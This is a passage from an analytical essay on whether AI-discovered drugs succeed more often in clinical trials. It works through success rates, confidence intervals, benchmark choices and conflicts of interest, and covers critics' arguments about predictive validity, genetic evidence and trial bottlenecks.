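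0.875 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.132

The likelihood of approval rises from 7.9% to 13.2%. A company would need about eight drugs entering Phase I for each approval, down from about 13. Using the IQVIA Institute's 75% instead of 87.5% would make the likelihood 11.4%.

The calculation assumes that the additional drugs do as well in Phase II as the ones that would have got there anyway. That could easily be false. If Phase I normally weeds out drugs that would have failed later, letting more of them through will lower the Phase II rate. If all the additional drugs failed in Phase II, the rate would fall to 17.2% and the likelihood of approval would return to 7.9%. Roland raises this objection and replies that the Phase II rate for AI-enabled programmes has not dropped. This is the best evidence that the Phase I gain will lead to more approvals, though its strength depends on how many of the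 institute's programmes had finished Phase II.

Santoro objects that the whole gain is in Phase I, the cheapest phase. He puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and $20 million or more in Phase III. At those costs and the 2011–2020 success rates, taking 1,000 drugs through trials costs $13.8 billion and yields 79 approvals. Raising the Phase I success rate to 87.5% increases the yield to 132 approvals, but the total cost rises to $20.4 billion because many more drugs go into Phase II. At that higher Phase I rate, the original $13.8 billion would cover only 674 drugs and yield 89 approvals.

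On a fixed trial budget, raising the Phase I success rate by two thirds produces about 13% more medicines (89 instead of 79). *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase II to a slow toll booth where a Ferrari waits as long as a Toyota. That is slightly too pessimistic, because the company still gets more medicines and also saves the laboratory cost of the 326 drugs it no longer needs to start. But for AI to double the industry's output, companies would need either much more money for trials or an improvement in Phase II as well.

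### How much 24 drugs and ten drugs can tell us

A small sample can give a misleading success rate by luck alone. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that are statistically compatible with the result. For 21 successes in 24, the exact method finds the lower end by asking how low the true rate could be before 21 or more successes became a surprise, meaning something that would happen only 2.5% of the time. With p for the true rate, that is the value of p for which

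P(21 or more successes in 24) = 2024p²¹(1−p)³ + 276p²²(1−p)² + 24p²³(1−p) + p²⁴ = 0.025

The lower end of the range is about 68%. The upper end is about 97%, the success rate at which 21 or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The same method gives a range of 12% to 74% for four successes in ten.

The Phase I interval is wide, but even its lower end is above the 52.0% that BIO found for the industry and the 65% at the top of the range Jayatunga's team used. The IQVIA Institute's later figure of 75% is inside the interval, so the two results are consistent. If the institute's three-year window ran from 2023 to 2025, the cohorts would overlap by only a year, so the later count would be largely independent support. The precision of the 75% is harder to judge because it depends on the number of programmes. If 15 of 20 programmes succeeded, the interval would run from 51% to 91%;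 if 75 of 100 did, it would run from 65% to 83%.

The Phase II interval is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it. It runs from 12%, which would be a very poor success rate, to 74%, which would be an exceptional improvement. With a Phase I rate of 87.5% and historical rates for the last two steps, those limits give a likelihood of approval of 5.6% and 34%. The interval also includes 17.2%, the Phase II rate that would cancel the whole Phase I gain. If the true rate were 17.2%, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about 8% of the time, so the result is some evidence against that rate but doesn't rule it out.

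### How many drugs it would take

Suppose AI-derived drugs really do succeed in Phase II 40% of the time, and the right figure for other drugs is 29%. Statisticians can calculate how many finished programmes it would take to detect the difference. They normally accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and ask for an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of finding one that does. Those choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve. If 29% is a fixed benchmark, the number needed is:

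n = [1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.29)² ≈ 140

The terms under the square roots measure how much a success rate varies by chance. The difference between the rates is in the denominator, so halving that difference would make the required number about four times as large.

A study with a matched comparison group would be fairer but would need more drugs. The second group's success rate would vary by chance too, so the calculation uses both groups and their average rate of 34.5%:

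n per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.345 × 0.655) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.29 × 0.71)]² ÷ (0.40 − 0.29)² ≈ 290

That means about 580 programmes in all. Both calculations treat every programme as independent, but drugs from one company share software, managers and often a theory of disease. They therefore tend to succeed or fail together, so the number needed is probably higher.

No one is close to having this much data. Even if all 117 drugs in Haque and Sai-Palm's count finished Phase II, there would still be fewer than 140. With only ten drugs, at least seven would have to succeed for the result to be statistically distinguishable from 29%. If the true success rate were 40%, that would happen about one time in 20. Huynh was therefore right that nobody had definitive proof of a Phase II gain of this size in May 2026.

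If AI doubled the Phase II success rate to 58%, about 20 finished programmes would probably be enough to detect the change against a fixed 29% baseline. Evidence of the dramatic improvement some people predict could therefore arrive within a few years, much sooner than evidence of a useful but moderate one.

### Forty per cent against what?

Whether 40% is a good result depends on what it is compared with. Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025) reuse the 2024 count in *2026 Healthcare Outlook*, a report from the investment data company PitchBook. In the text, they describe the 40% as in line with historical averages, as Jayatunga's team did. A table on the next page presents the same 40% as a 38% improvement over BIO's 29%.

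In the table, Phase I success also rises from 52% to 80%, Phase III from 58% to 60% and regulatory approval from 91% to 92%. Together with the Phase II increase, these changes take the overall likelihood of approval from 7.9% to 17.7%. If Phase II had stayed at 29%, the total would have been 12.8%. Half of the projected gain therefore depends on counting the Phase II result as an improvement, although the text of the same report calls that result normal and it is based on ten drugs. No results from AI-derived drugs support the small increases in Phase III and approval.

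BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* repeated the more flattering comparison, that 40% "still tops" the industry average of 29%. It also reported that AI-focused biotechs had completed just ten clinical trials, but PitchBook's figure of ten counted only Phase II trials.

The benchmark is even lower for cancer drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates from 2017 to 2025 that imply success rates of 35.3% in Phase I and 20.8% in Phase II. The table below shows how often ordinary drugs would match the 2024 results by chance under several possible benchmarks.

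| Phase and result | Benchmark | Benchmark rate | Chance of doing at least this well by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, 21 of 24 | BIO, all diseases, 2011–2020 | 52.0% | 0.03% |
| Phase I, 21 of 24 | Top of the 2024 authors' range | 65% | 1.3% |
| Phase I, 21 of 24 | Chancellor, 2006–08 (more than 75%) | 75% | 11% |
| Phase II, 4 of 10 | Singhera and colleagues, cancer only | 20.8% | 14% |
| Phase II, 4 of 10 | BIO, all diseases, 2011–2020 | 28.9% | 32% |
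| Phase II, 4 of 10 | Top of the 2024 authors' range | 40% | 62% |

In Phase II, the result looks ordinary or much better depending on the benchmark, but luck could reasonably explain it in every row. In Phase I, luck is a poor explanation unless the benchmark is as high as the industry's own rate in 2006–08, when most companies ran Phase I purely as a safety check. If AI-native biotechs still do this, much of their advantage over today's average could come from using a test that is easier to pass. The IQVIA Institute's comparison with similar companies should reduce this problem if companies of similar size also use Phase I in a similar way.

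BIO also counts a drug once for each disease it is tested in, while Jayatunga's team counted each molecule once. If they credited a molecule with success when it worked in any one disease, their rate would be higher than BIO's for the same drugs. For example, a molecule with two independent Phase II programmes, each with a 28.9% chance of success, has a 49% chance of succeeding in at least one. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because most small biotechs test a drug in only one or two diseases at first, but the 40% success rate for molecules and the 29% rate for programmes are still not directly comparable.

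### Known targets and old drugs

AI-derived drugs might also do well because their makers chose targets that were already well understood. Singhera and colleagues relay an objection by Bender and colleagues that established biology, rather than AI, explains the Phase I success. When other drugs have already acted on a target without harming people, developers of a new drug for that target know that acting on it can be safe. Jayatunga's team listed well-validated targets among the possible reasons for their result. According to Roland, most AI-designed molecules in the IQVIA cohort were for known targets, which makes the objection more plausible.

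Companies that do not use AI also favor known targets, so the objection holds only if AI-native biotechs choose them more often, and neither count includes that comparison. Known targets should also help in Phase II, because earlier drugs may have shown that acting on the target benefits patients. If safe choices were the whole explanation, the success rate should be higher in both phases. It is higher in both when measured against PitchBook's benchmark, so the objection should worry those who accept that benchmark more than those who think the Phase II result is ordinary.

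PitchBook's analysts suggest the opposite explanation, that the high Phase I rate may reflect better target selection, since models can combine genetic, patient and other data to find the mechanisms of a disease. This may avoid some targets with dangerous side effects. But the main benefit of better targets should appear in Phase II, where the evidence for an improvement is weakest.

Repurposed drugs are a more serious but less discussed problem for the 2024 count. Before 2020, most AI-derived drugs in trials were existing drugs for which AI had suggested a new use. By 2023 their share had fallen to about 15%. A drug that had completed Phase II by December 2023 would usually have entered trials several years earlier, when repurposed drugs were still common. Repurposed drugs therefore probably made up a larger share of the drugs with results than of all 75.

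Doctors often know a lot about the safety of such drugs before the new trials begin, so the drugs' success in Phase I is no evidence that AI designs safer molecules. The authors sorted drugs by type to see whether success rates differed, but dividing 24 drugs into five overlapping groups leaves only a few in each. Prior safety knowledge is less of a problem for the IQVIA comparison, because its cohort is more recent and mostly consists of drugs that AI helped to design.

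### The mix of diseases

The large share of cancer drugs seems at first to help the proponents. Cancer drugs fail more often than most others, so a group that is half cancer drugs ought to have a below-average success rate. Mixing equal parts of the cancer Phase I rate and the industry's 52.0% gives a benchmark of about 44%, and AI-derived drugs beat that by even more than they beat BIO's average. (The two rates come from different databases, and the industry's average already includes cancer, so this is only a rough adjustment.)

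However, the adjustment may not fit the drugs that had finished. Half of the drugs in Phases I and II were for cancer, and cancer trials tend to take longer because they have to find patients and raise the dose in steps, while a safety trial in healthy volunteers can be over in months. In a pipeline growing by 60% a year, most drugs have entered recently, so those with results by any given date will tend to be the ones with short trials. Cancer drugs could easily have made up a smaller share of the 24 completed drugs than of the pipeline. If so, the 44% benchmark is too low, and some of the apparent advantage comes from which trials finished first.

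This timing problem will shrink as results from the slower trials come in. Until then, it may affect even the IQVIA comparison, because Roland does not mention matching by disease.

### What counts as a success

BIO and Citeline would count DSP-1181, an early AI-designed drug, as a failure because its developers abandoned it after Phase I. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, a review, describes its safety profile as favourable, so it would count as a success if safety were the only criterion. The review also concludes that AI-derived compounds have progressed through trials at about the same rate as traditional ones. That is hard to reconcile with 21 successes in 24 unless the two analyses use different drugs or definitions.

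Proponents argue that business decisions hide how good the drugs are. According to the summary of the 2024 paper, its Phase I failures often had commercial rather than technical causes, and several drugs stopped in Phase II because of changed priorities or operational trouble. If three of the six Phase II failures were of this kind, excluding them would raise the success rate to four in seven, or 57%, with an interval of 18% to 90%. The industry's 28.9% also counts drugs that companies dropped for business reasons, so a fair comparison would exclude such drugs from both rates. Companies may also describe a disappointing result as a change in strategy because that sounds better to investors.

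Ample funding can instead push the rate up. Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech* reports, from PitchBook data, that AI-native biotechs raised funds in 2024 at a median valuation of $78 million, against $40 million for all biopharma companies. A well-funded company can more easily pay for Phase II, and it has a strong reason to continue if its one advanced drug is also the main proof that its software works. Some of the high Phase I rate may reflect this willingness to continue. Roland's argument about Phase II applies here too. If companies were advancing many weak drugs, more should be failing in Phase II. The IQVIA Institute did not find that, and the ten drugs in the 2024 count are too few to show it.

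The label "AI-derived" is another weak point. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* criticises the 2024 count for covering everything from drugs where AI helped find a starting compound to drugs where it drove the whole process. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, separate older computer methods, such as simulating how a protein moves, from machine learning that measurably helped make a particular drug. For the four difficult cancer targets they studied, laboratory work and the older methods were decisive. If a company calls all of its computation "AI", the count can include drugs to which machine learning contributed little. Including them does not necessarily raise the success rate, but it makes it hard to know what caused the rate.

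The effect of reporting bias is easier to bound. The *Risk-Tiered* review notes that much of the outcome data came from company announcements, and companies announce successes more readily than failures. Of the 75 drugs, 51 had no recorded Phase I completion. The true success rate among finished drugs would be 52% if about 16 of those 51 were unrecorded failures, and 65% if eight were. Sixteen seems like a lot for companies that investors watch closely, but eight is conceivable, especially if companies stopped reporting on some trials. Reporting bias alone probably does not explain the Phase I advantage, but together with repurposed drugs and easier trials it could explain a good part of it.

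### Who does the counting

Nearly everyone who has published a success rate stands to gain from a high one. Dimensions' *AI discovered drugs and the future of pharma R&D* attributes the 2024 paper to people affiliated with BCG, which advises drug companies on AI. IQVIA sells data and runs trials. PitchBook sells research to investors, and its analysts concluded that the trial data justify the doubled valuations of AI-native companies. They also recommended early-stage biotech as an investment with better returns than those of 2012 to 2014. Haque and Sai-Palm declared no financial relationships, but the figures they published from their count do not include a success rate.

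These interests are a good reason to want the underlying lists of drugs, so that others can check which ones the analysts included and how they judged them, but only a weak reason to think the numbers are false. BCG's team could have compared their 40% with BIO's 28.9%, as PitchBook later did, and announced an improvement in both phases, but they chose the less flattering benchmark. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials*, BCG's own page about the paper, Jayanth describes better results in Phases II and III as a hope for the future. Roland volunteers that the IQVIA cohort is small and that its Phase II rate is no better than that of its peers. IntuitionLabs reports that even the 2025 paper on rentosertib, the drug with which Insilico hopes to prove its methods, cautioned that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others.

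## The case that human biology is the obstacle

AI-derived drugs seem to get through Phase I more often than other drugs, but through Phase II only about as often. Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell, David Shaywitz and colleagues offered a possible explanation in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery — what it is, where we stand and the path forward*, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. They called the evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and argued that companies have mostly used AI to find and improve molecules, because that is where the data are, and have made much less progress in predicting whether a molecule will help a patient.

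### Why AI work gathers around molecules

AI needs enough relevant observations, a goal precise enough to optimise, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy to do well, according to Shaywitz's (2026) account of the paper in *AI in Drug R&D*. Lilly's production lines and protein shape prediction both meet these conditions. AlphaFold's developers had decades of laboratory measurements to train it on. Proteins also fold in much the same way across very distantly related species, so one model could use data from all of them.

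Data about disease are much harder to combine. A compound's effect on one type of cell at one dose may reveal little about its effect in a patient, and the same experiment can give different results in different laboratories. Merging many such datasets therefore doesn't necessarily produce a more informative one. Bender has held this view for years. In lecture slides, Bender (2021) wrote that researchers do not understand the biological system well enough to know what they should measure, so "we label what we can measure".

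Binding to a protein is the easiest property of a compound to measure, but it is only one of the properties a drug needs. Public databases list more than a million ligands, compounds that bind to a biological target and have some effect, but there are only a few thousand marketed drugs. The industry already has plenty of ligands, and software that produces them faster adds more.

Developers also tend to choose diseases with plentiful data. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* lists AI-assisted compounds in trials, and cancer programmes dominate the list. It attributes this largely to the data available on kinases, enzymes that many cancer drugs block, and warns against concluding that AI works better in cancer than in other diseases.

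Bender and colleagues also object to how researchers judge the models. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even though one is good at spotting the few best compounds and the other at rejecting dangerous ones, so which is better depends on the decision a team has to make. They also distinguish validating a model from validating the process that uses it. Even a very accurate model makes no difference if the team would have run the same experiments and advanced the same compound without it.

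In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, and that very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II. It may simply be too early to expect clinical results. Drugs take more than ten years on average to go from Phase I to approval, so few would have got beyond Phase II by now even if AI worked very well. Primack and Rychlewski answer that many proponents promised to shorten those timelines. This is a fair criticism of the promises, but it doesn't show whether the drugs now in trials will succeed.

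### What a fifth fewer failures would save

Bender and colleagues modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and the probability of success at different points in drug development. According to Shaywitz, improving the probability of clinical success had the largest effect, especially around Phase II. The approach goes back to a 2021 paper by Bender and Isidro Cortés-Ciriano. Szalay, who works at the AI drug company Turbine, used that paper's figures to estimate the saving from a 20% cut at each stage in either the failure rate (for example, from 30% to 24%) or the cost, whichever saved more. The estimated total was slightly over $1 billion per new drug.

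Anyone can check the importance of Phase II with a simpler calculation. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues, then at Lilly, published success rates of 54%, 34% and 70% for Phases I, II and III, and 91% for the regulator's review. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives their combined success rate for the three phases as 12.8%, which matches the product of the separate rates. Paul and colleagues put the cost of taking one drug through each of the four steps at $15 million, $40 million, $150 million and $40 million. These costs are much higher than Santoro's averages per trial because a drug may go through several trials in one phase.

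To get one approval, a company has to pay for all the drugs that fail along the way. Dividing the cost of each step by the chance that a drug starting it will eventually win approval gives, in millions of dollars:

15 ÷ (0.54 × 0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91) + 40 ÷ (0.34 × 0.70 × 0.91) + 150 ÷ (0.70 × 0.91) + 40 ÷ 0.91 ≈ 592

The table breaks this total down and shows the effect of improving one step at a time, either by preventing a fifth of its failures or by cutting its cost by a fifth.

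| Step | Drugs needed per approval | Spending per approval | Saved by a fifth fewer failures | Saved by a fifth lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 8.6 | $128m | $19m | $26m |
| Phase II | 4.6 | $185m | $88m | $37m |
| Phase III | 1.6 | $235m | $43m | $47m |
| Regulator's review | 1.1 | $44m | $11m | $9m |

Preventing failures in Phase II saves about twice as much as preventing them in Phase III and more than four times as much as in Phase I, partly because the company has already paid for a Phase I programme for every drug that reaches Phase II. Of the $88 million saved by preventing Phase II failures, about $52 million comes from running fewer Phase II programmes and $36 million from needing fewer drugs in Phase I. Reducing failures through better prediction is clearly worth more than cutting trial costs in Phase II, but slightly less in Phases I and III.

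The result does not depend on Paul's success rates, which were somewhat high. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites a Phase II rate of 30.7% for 2006 to 2015, compared with Paul's 34%. With BIO's rates for 2011 to 2020 and the same costs, spending per approval rises to about $786 million. Cutting failures by a fifth would then save $30 million in Phase I, $150 million in Phase II and $94 million in Phase III.

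The size of Phase II's lead depends on what counts as an equal improvement. Phase II has the highest failure rate, so preventing a fifth of its failures raises its success rate by about 13 percentage points, compared with 9 in Phase I and 6 in Phase III. If each phase's success rate instead rose by five percentage points from Paul's figures, the savings would be $11 million for Phase I, $40 million for Phase II and $37 million for Phase III, leaving Phase II only narrowly ahead. The calculation also leaves out how hard each improvement would be to achieve, and the central argument of Bender and colleagues is that Phase II is the hardest to improve.

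Szalay also writes that cutting failures by 20% at every step would halve the total cost of a project. On Paul's figures, doing this at all four clinical steps would save only about a quarter of the total, or $145 million. Cutting failures in laboratory work would add something to that saving.

### Predictive validity

If Phase II matters so much, companies need laboratory tests that predict which drugs will pass it. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, define a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates would match the ranking from a more definitive later measure, given large enough samples. For drug research, the ultimate measure is success in patients or approval by a regulator. Scannell and Bosley express predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

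A test can be reliable, giving the same answer every time, but have low predictive validity because it has little to do with human disease. Repeating an unreliable test many times makes the average more dependable, but it doesn't make a test on the wrong kind of cell more relevant to patients.

In their model, every candidate has a test score, Y, and a true quality, R, and both follow a bell curve. The company advances candidates whose score is above a threshold y, and a candidate really works if its quality is above a threshold r. The share of advanced candidates that really work is:

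P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

The table applies this formula to a case where one candidate in 100 would work. A company that tests more candidates can be more selective, so each column to the right represents a screen ten times as large as the one before it.

| Correlation between test and patient outcome | Keep the top 1 in 1,000 | Keep the top 1 in 10,000 | Keep the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
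| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 46% |

If screening scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how well compounds work in patients, testing ten times as many compounds raises the share of good picks from 14% to 21%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead increases that share to 23% without testing more compounds. At a correlation of 0.1, even testing a hundred times as many compounds barely helps, because the top-ranked ones score well mostly for reasons unrelated to their effects in patients.

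Scannell and Bosley found that across much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1, which most scientists would consider a small difference, had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in the number of candidates. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues estimate that raising the correlation of all laboratory work combined from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars for each drug that enters Phase I.

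Suppose an AI model's predictions have a correlation of 0.9 with a laboratory test, and the test has a correlation of 0.4 with patient outcomes. If the model has learned about patients only through that test, its own correlation with patient outcomes will be about 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, slightly lower than the test's. The model may still be extremely useful because it can score a billion compounds overnight. But using the model and the test together can be worse than using one alone, since Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second test can lower the share of good picks if it correlates closely with the first but poorly with the outcome.

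In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI data from poor biological models just increases the number of "wrong answers you can generate per second". But the bottom row of the table shows that a larger screen helps a lot when the test is good, and Scannell said it is best to have both quality and quantity. On this view, AI could be very valuable to companies with a good test and nearly worthless to the rest.

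### How strong is the evidence for this?

The mathematics is sound, but the correlations have to be assumed because nobody can measure most of them directly. Companies test in people only the candidates that passed their laboratory tests, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Even with the right data, telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence would take hundreds of candidates. The model also applies best when fewer than about 10% of candidates would work, so it suits laboratory research better than later trials.

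The evidence for this view is mostly historical. Around 1930, researchers looking for antibacterial drugs tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested around ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins and had less success. Direct-acting drugs against the hepatitis C virus were impractical to develop until scientists invented replicons, pieces of viral genetic material that copy themselves in cultured cells. Replicons gave researchers a test that reflected what the virus does in people, and effective drugs followed.

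The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a trend Scannell named Eroom's law (Moore spelled backwards). It fell roughly a hundredfold in total, even as combinatorial chemistry let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Bender and colleagues take this as a reason to expect less from AI, because to transform drug research it would have to do something these earlier technologies did not.

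Scannell and Bosley suggest that the industry stops using its best tests once they have produced good drugs. A good model of stomach acid secretion led to safe, effective ulcer drugs, which later became cheap generics and left little reason to develop more. Cell lines grown from tumours predict poorly, so cancer remains largely unsolved and researchers keep using those cell lines. The average test in use may therefore have got worse even as technology improved.

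Human biology explains only part of the decline. When Scannell and colleagues described Eroom's law in 2012, they also blamed competition from the growing stock of good cheap drugs, stricter regulation and a habit of spending more without getting more. Better laboratory tests would not remove any of these causes. The decline has also stopped. Scannell told Lubroth that productivity has been roughly flat since 2010, and the 2022 paper on predictive validity cites an analysis that attributes part of the recent rise in approvals to genetics and to simple rare diseases that are easier to model. If that analysis is right, companies can make progress by choosing their problems well, without waiting for a general understanding of biology.

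Some of the obstacle is commercial, and AI does little to change the incentives. A company can patent a molecule, but it usually cannot keep competitors from benefiting from a better disease model. Cancer researchers told Scannell that once they published early trial results, competitors would learn their target and could develop drugs against it without having paid for the model. Scientists who admit that their disease model is poor also risk having their programme cut. Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies might pay for better tests, since the benefits are widely shared.

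### What genetic evidence adds

Some evidence about targets comes from people who inherit a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active. Researchers can check whether these people get a disease more or less often than others. The variant works a little like a weak drug taken from birth. If people with a less active form of a protein have fewer heart attacks, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent heart attacks too.

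In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested how well genetic evidence tracks drug success. They used Citeline's records to compile 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a drug target and a disease that a company had tried to treat through that target. Of these, 2,166 (7.3%) closely matched one of 81,939 links between genes and human traits. Pairs with this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as pairs without it. If an unsupported programme had a 7% chance of reaching the market, a supported one would have about an 18% chance.

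In most disease areas, genetic evidence helped most in Phases II and III and least in Phase I. Counts of AI-derived drugs show nearly the opposite pattern, with an advantage in Phase I and none yet demonstrated in Phase II. Bender and colleagues would predict both patterns, because genetic evidence helps show whether the target matters to the disease, and molecular design mostly does not.

The figure of 2.6 describes a retrospective link, so it does not mean that a company adopting genetics would multiply its success by that amount. Researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the programmes had begun, so it seldom guided the choice of target. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review, concludes that the benefit of using genetics to choose targets in advance remains unclear. But since most of the evidence came later, it could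 hardly have led companies to favour the supported programmes, so the association probably reflects something real about the targets.

A genetic link is also far from enough to make a drug. Large studies of type 2 diabetes have raised the number of associated genes from 217 to 862, but only two of the 645 added genes were targets of drugs already on the market. The share was much higher for rare inherited forms of diabetes, where a single faulty gene causes the disease, with four of 19 genes being marketed targets. Many of the other genes may encode proteins that no current drug can reach, or proteins that a drug would have to make more active, which is usually harder than blocking them.

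Companies still make little use of genetic evidence. It supports only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs in active trials, compared with 4.2% of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have taken just 1.1% of all genetically supported pairs into trials. One reason is that most of the evidence is new, and programmes that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years to reach their first trial.

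The potential saving is worthwhile but not revolutionary. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* cites a prediction that raising the share of drugs with genetic support from 15% to 50% would cut research spending per launched drug by 22%, plus or minus 13 percentage points. That prediction uses an older estimate that genetic support only doubles the odds of approval, and its 15% was counted differently from Minikel's 4.8%.

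### Language models and messy data

Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, made a similar argument about biology on a podcast in early 2026. He said that large language models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because they had learned from human language. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Ricks accepted that machines can predict a protein's structure, but called this perhaps a thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery. He wants more models of this narrow type, each trained on specialised data for one prediction problem, because the rules of biology, unlike those of language, vary from one problem to the next.

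The part about language models may already be out of date, since general models have improved quickly during 2026. The rest of the argument would hold even if they became excellent at chemistry. Ricks said humans themselves are "like a toddler" in the language of biology. A model trained on everything scientists have written about Alzheimer's disease could still fail to identify which protein to block, because scientists may never have run the necessary experiments.

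Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes about the drug industry for *Science*, is less sure than Ricks that better data would be enough. In a post on the Bender paper, quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, Lowe wrote that nobody knows how cell data should be cleaned up and categorised for machine learning, and "honestly, we don't even know if it can be". The narrow model Ricks wants would still need consistent measurements, and Lowe doubts that researchers can extract them from much of the existing data.

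Lowe, Bender and Scannell may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately. In an earlier essay for the OECD, Scannell expected AI's near-term effect on drug discovery to be modest, and relied on two papers by Bender and Cortés-Ciriano and several of Lowe's posts. Scannell and Bender have since written the 2026 paper together. Scannell is not opposed to AI, and advises several companies that use it.

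### More candidates for the same trials

Even if AI produces many more promising molecules, someone has to test them in people. Bruce Booth, a biotech venture capitalist, argued in October 2026 that abundant candidates would crowd the same trials. Scannell told Lubroth that when one part of the process becomes cheaper, "traffic jams" or oversupply can appear elsewhere, and the profits may go to whoever controls the remaining bottleneck. Those would probably be the large companies that can afford Phase III, rather than the AI-native biotechs that created the surplus.

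Many drug developers already pursue the same targets. Shaywitz cites figures from Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI-native biotech insitro, showing that about a quarter of drug–target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs directed at it. The number of new targets entering the pipeline each year had fallen sharply, although the pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade. If AI makes it easier and cheaper to develop another drug for a well-known target, that drug still adds little for patients who did not respond to the existing ones.

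More candidates could still help if companies had some ability to pick the better ones. Suppose trials have room for 100 drugs, and AI doubles the number available from 100 to 200. At BIO's 7.9% likelihood of approval, picking 100 of the 200 at random would still produce about eight approvals. If companies instead ranked all 200 by a mediocre test, with a correlation of 0.3 with patient outcomes, and took the top half, they would get about 11. The gain depends on the extra candidates being as good on average as the old ones and not all acting on the same few targets.

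### Using AI to choose targets

Supporters of AI can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that AI can help choose targets and the patients most likely to respond, as well as design molecules. Rentosertib, a drug whose target AI identified, has already reached trials. Genetics also now relies partly on machine learning. When a study links a disease to a stretch of DNA containing several genes, a machine-learning score estimates which of them is responsible. Minikel and colleagues found that programmes did better when this score was higher, so AI already contributes to the genetic evidence that critics hold up as a model.

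Bender and colleagues' argument does not rule this out. They want researchers to start with the decisions that matter most, work backwards to the measurements that could inform them, and show that a laboratory result predicts a clinical one before collecting such results on a large scale. Shaywitz adds that a prediction can be useful before anyone understands why it works, provided the early measurement is reliably linked to the patient's outcome. Scannell told Lubroth that some AI companies start from human data and take the biology seriously, and named Noetik as a likely example. Scannell thinks others chose their laboratory tests because they were easy to automate.

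People inside AI companies admit that this is the harder task. *AI After Drug Development*, an Asterisk article by a Noetik employee, argues that the industry rarely lacks ideas for drugs and that the real problem is the expense of testing each one. It also says that few companies work on predicting clinical results because no one really knows how to do it well.

Szalay says it is hard to train AI models on biomarkers, measurements such as a blood or genetic test that indicate who will respond to a drug. Training requires many comparable examples, but every patient's biochemistry is slightly different. A cancer patient who returns after treatment usually has a changed tumour, and so is effectively a new case. Without results from patients who have already taken the drug, there is little to train on. Szalay also concedes that using AI to find new uses for old drugs has not been "wildly successful".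 Szalay works for an AI drug company, and so has more reason to promote these methods than to play them down.

The critics may also overstate how much of the problem lies in choosing the target. As Shaywitz acknowledges, a weak compound or a poorly designed trial can also make a drug fail on efficacy. Better molecules could prevent some of those failures and raise the Phase II success rate, even if nobody understood the disease any better. No published breakdown separates these failures from the ones caused by a wrong target, so it is hard to know how much AI could raise success rates through better chemistry alone.

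Future trial results could settle much of this if analysts grouped them by what AI contributed to each drug. If Bender and colleagues are right, drugs whose targets AI chose from good human data should do better than others in Phase II, while drugs that AI only designed, for known targets, should do about as well as their competitors. AI chose the target in only a minority of the programmes in the IQVIA Institute's cohort, so the cohort's average Phase II success rate is weak evidence of whether AI can choose targets well.

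## The case that the gains are still to come

Critics and supporters of AI drug discovery mostly agree that the clinical record so far is thin. Supporters add that it is out of date. Developers of a drug that finished Phase II in mid-2026 usually chose the molecule around 2021, so the trial result is evidence about the software of that time. If the supporters are right, it is too early for trial results to reflect today's methods.

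### How far the results lag behind the methods

Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an August 2026 essay by Daphne Koller of insitro, gathers published durations for each step. It relies mainly on the 2010 model by Paul and colleagues. That model allows 12 months for the laboratory and animal work that regulators require before human trials, 18 months for Phase I, 30 months each for Phases II and III, and 18 months from the regulatory application to launch. That makes five years from choosing a molecule to finishing Phase II, and nine years to launch.

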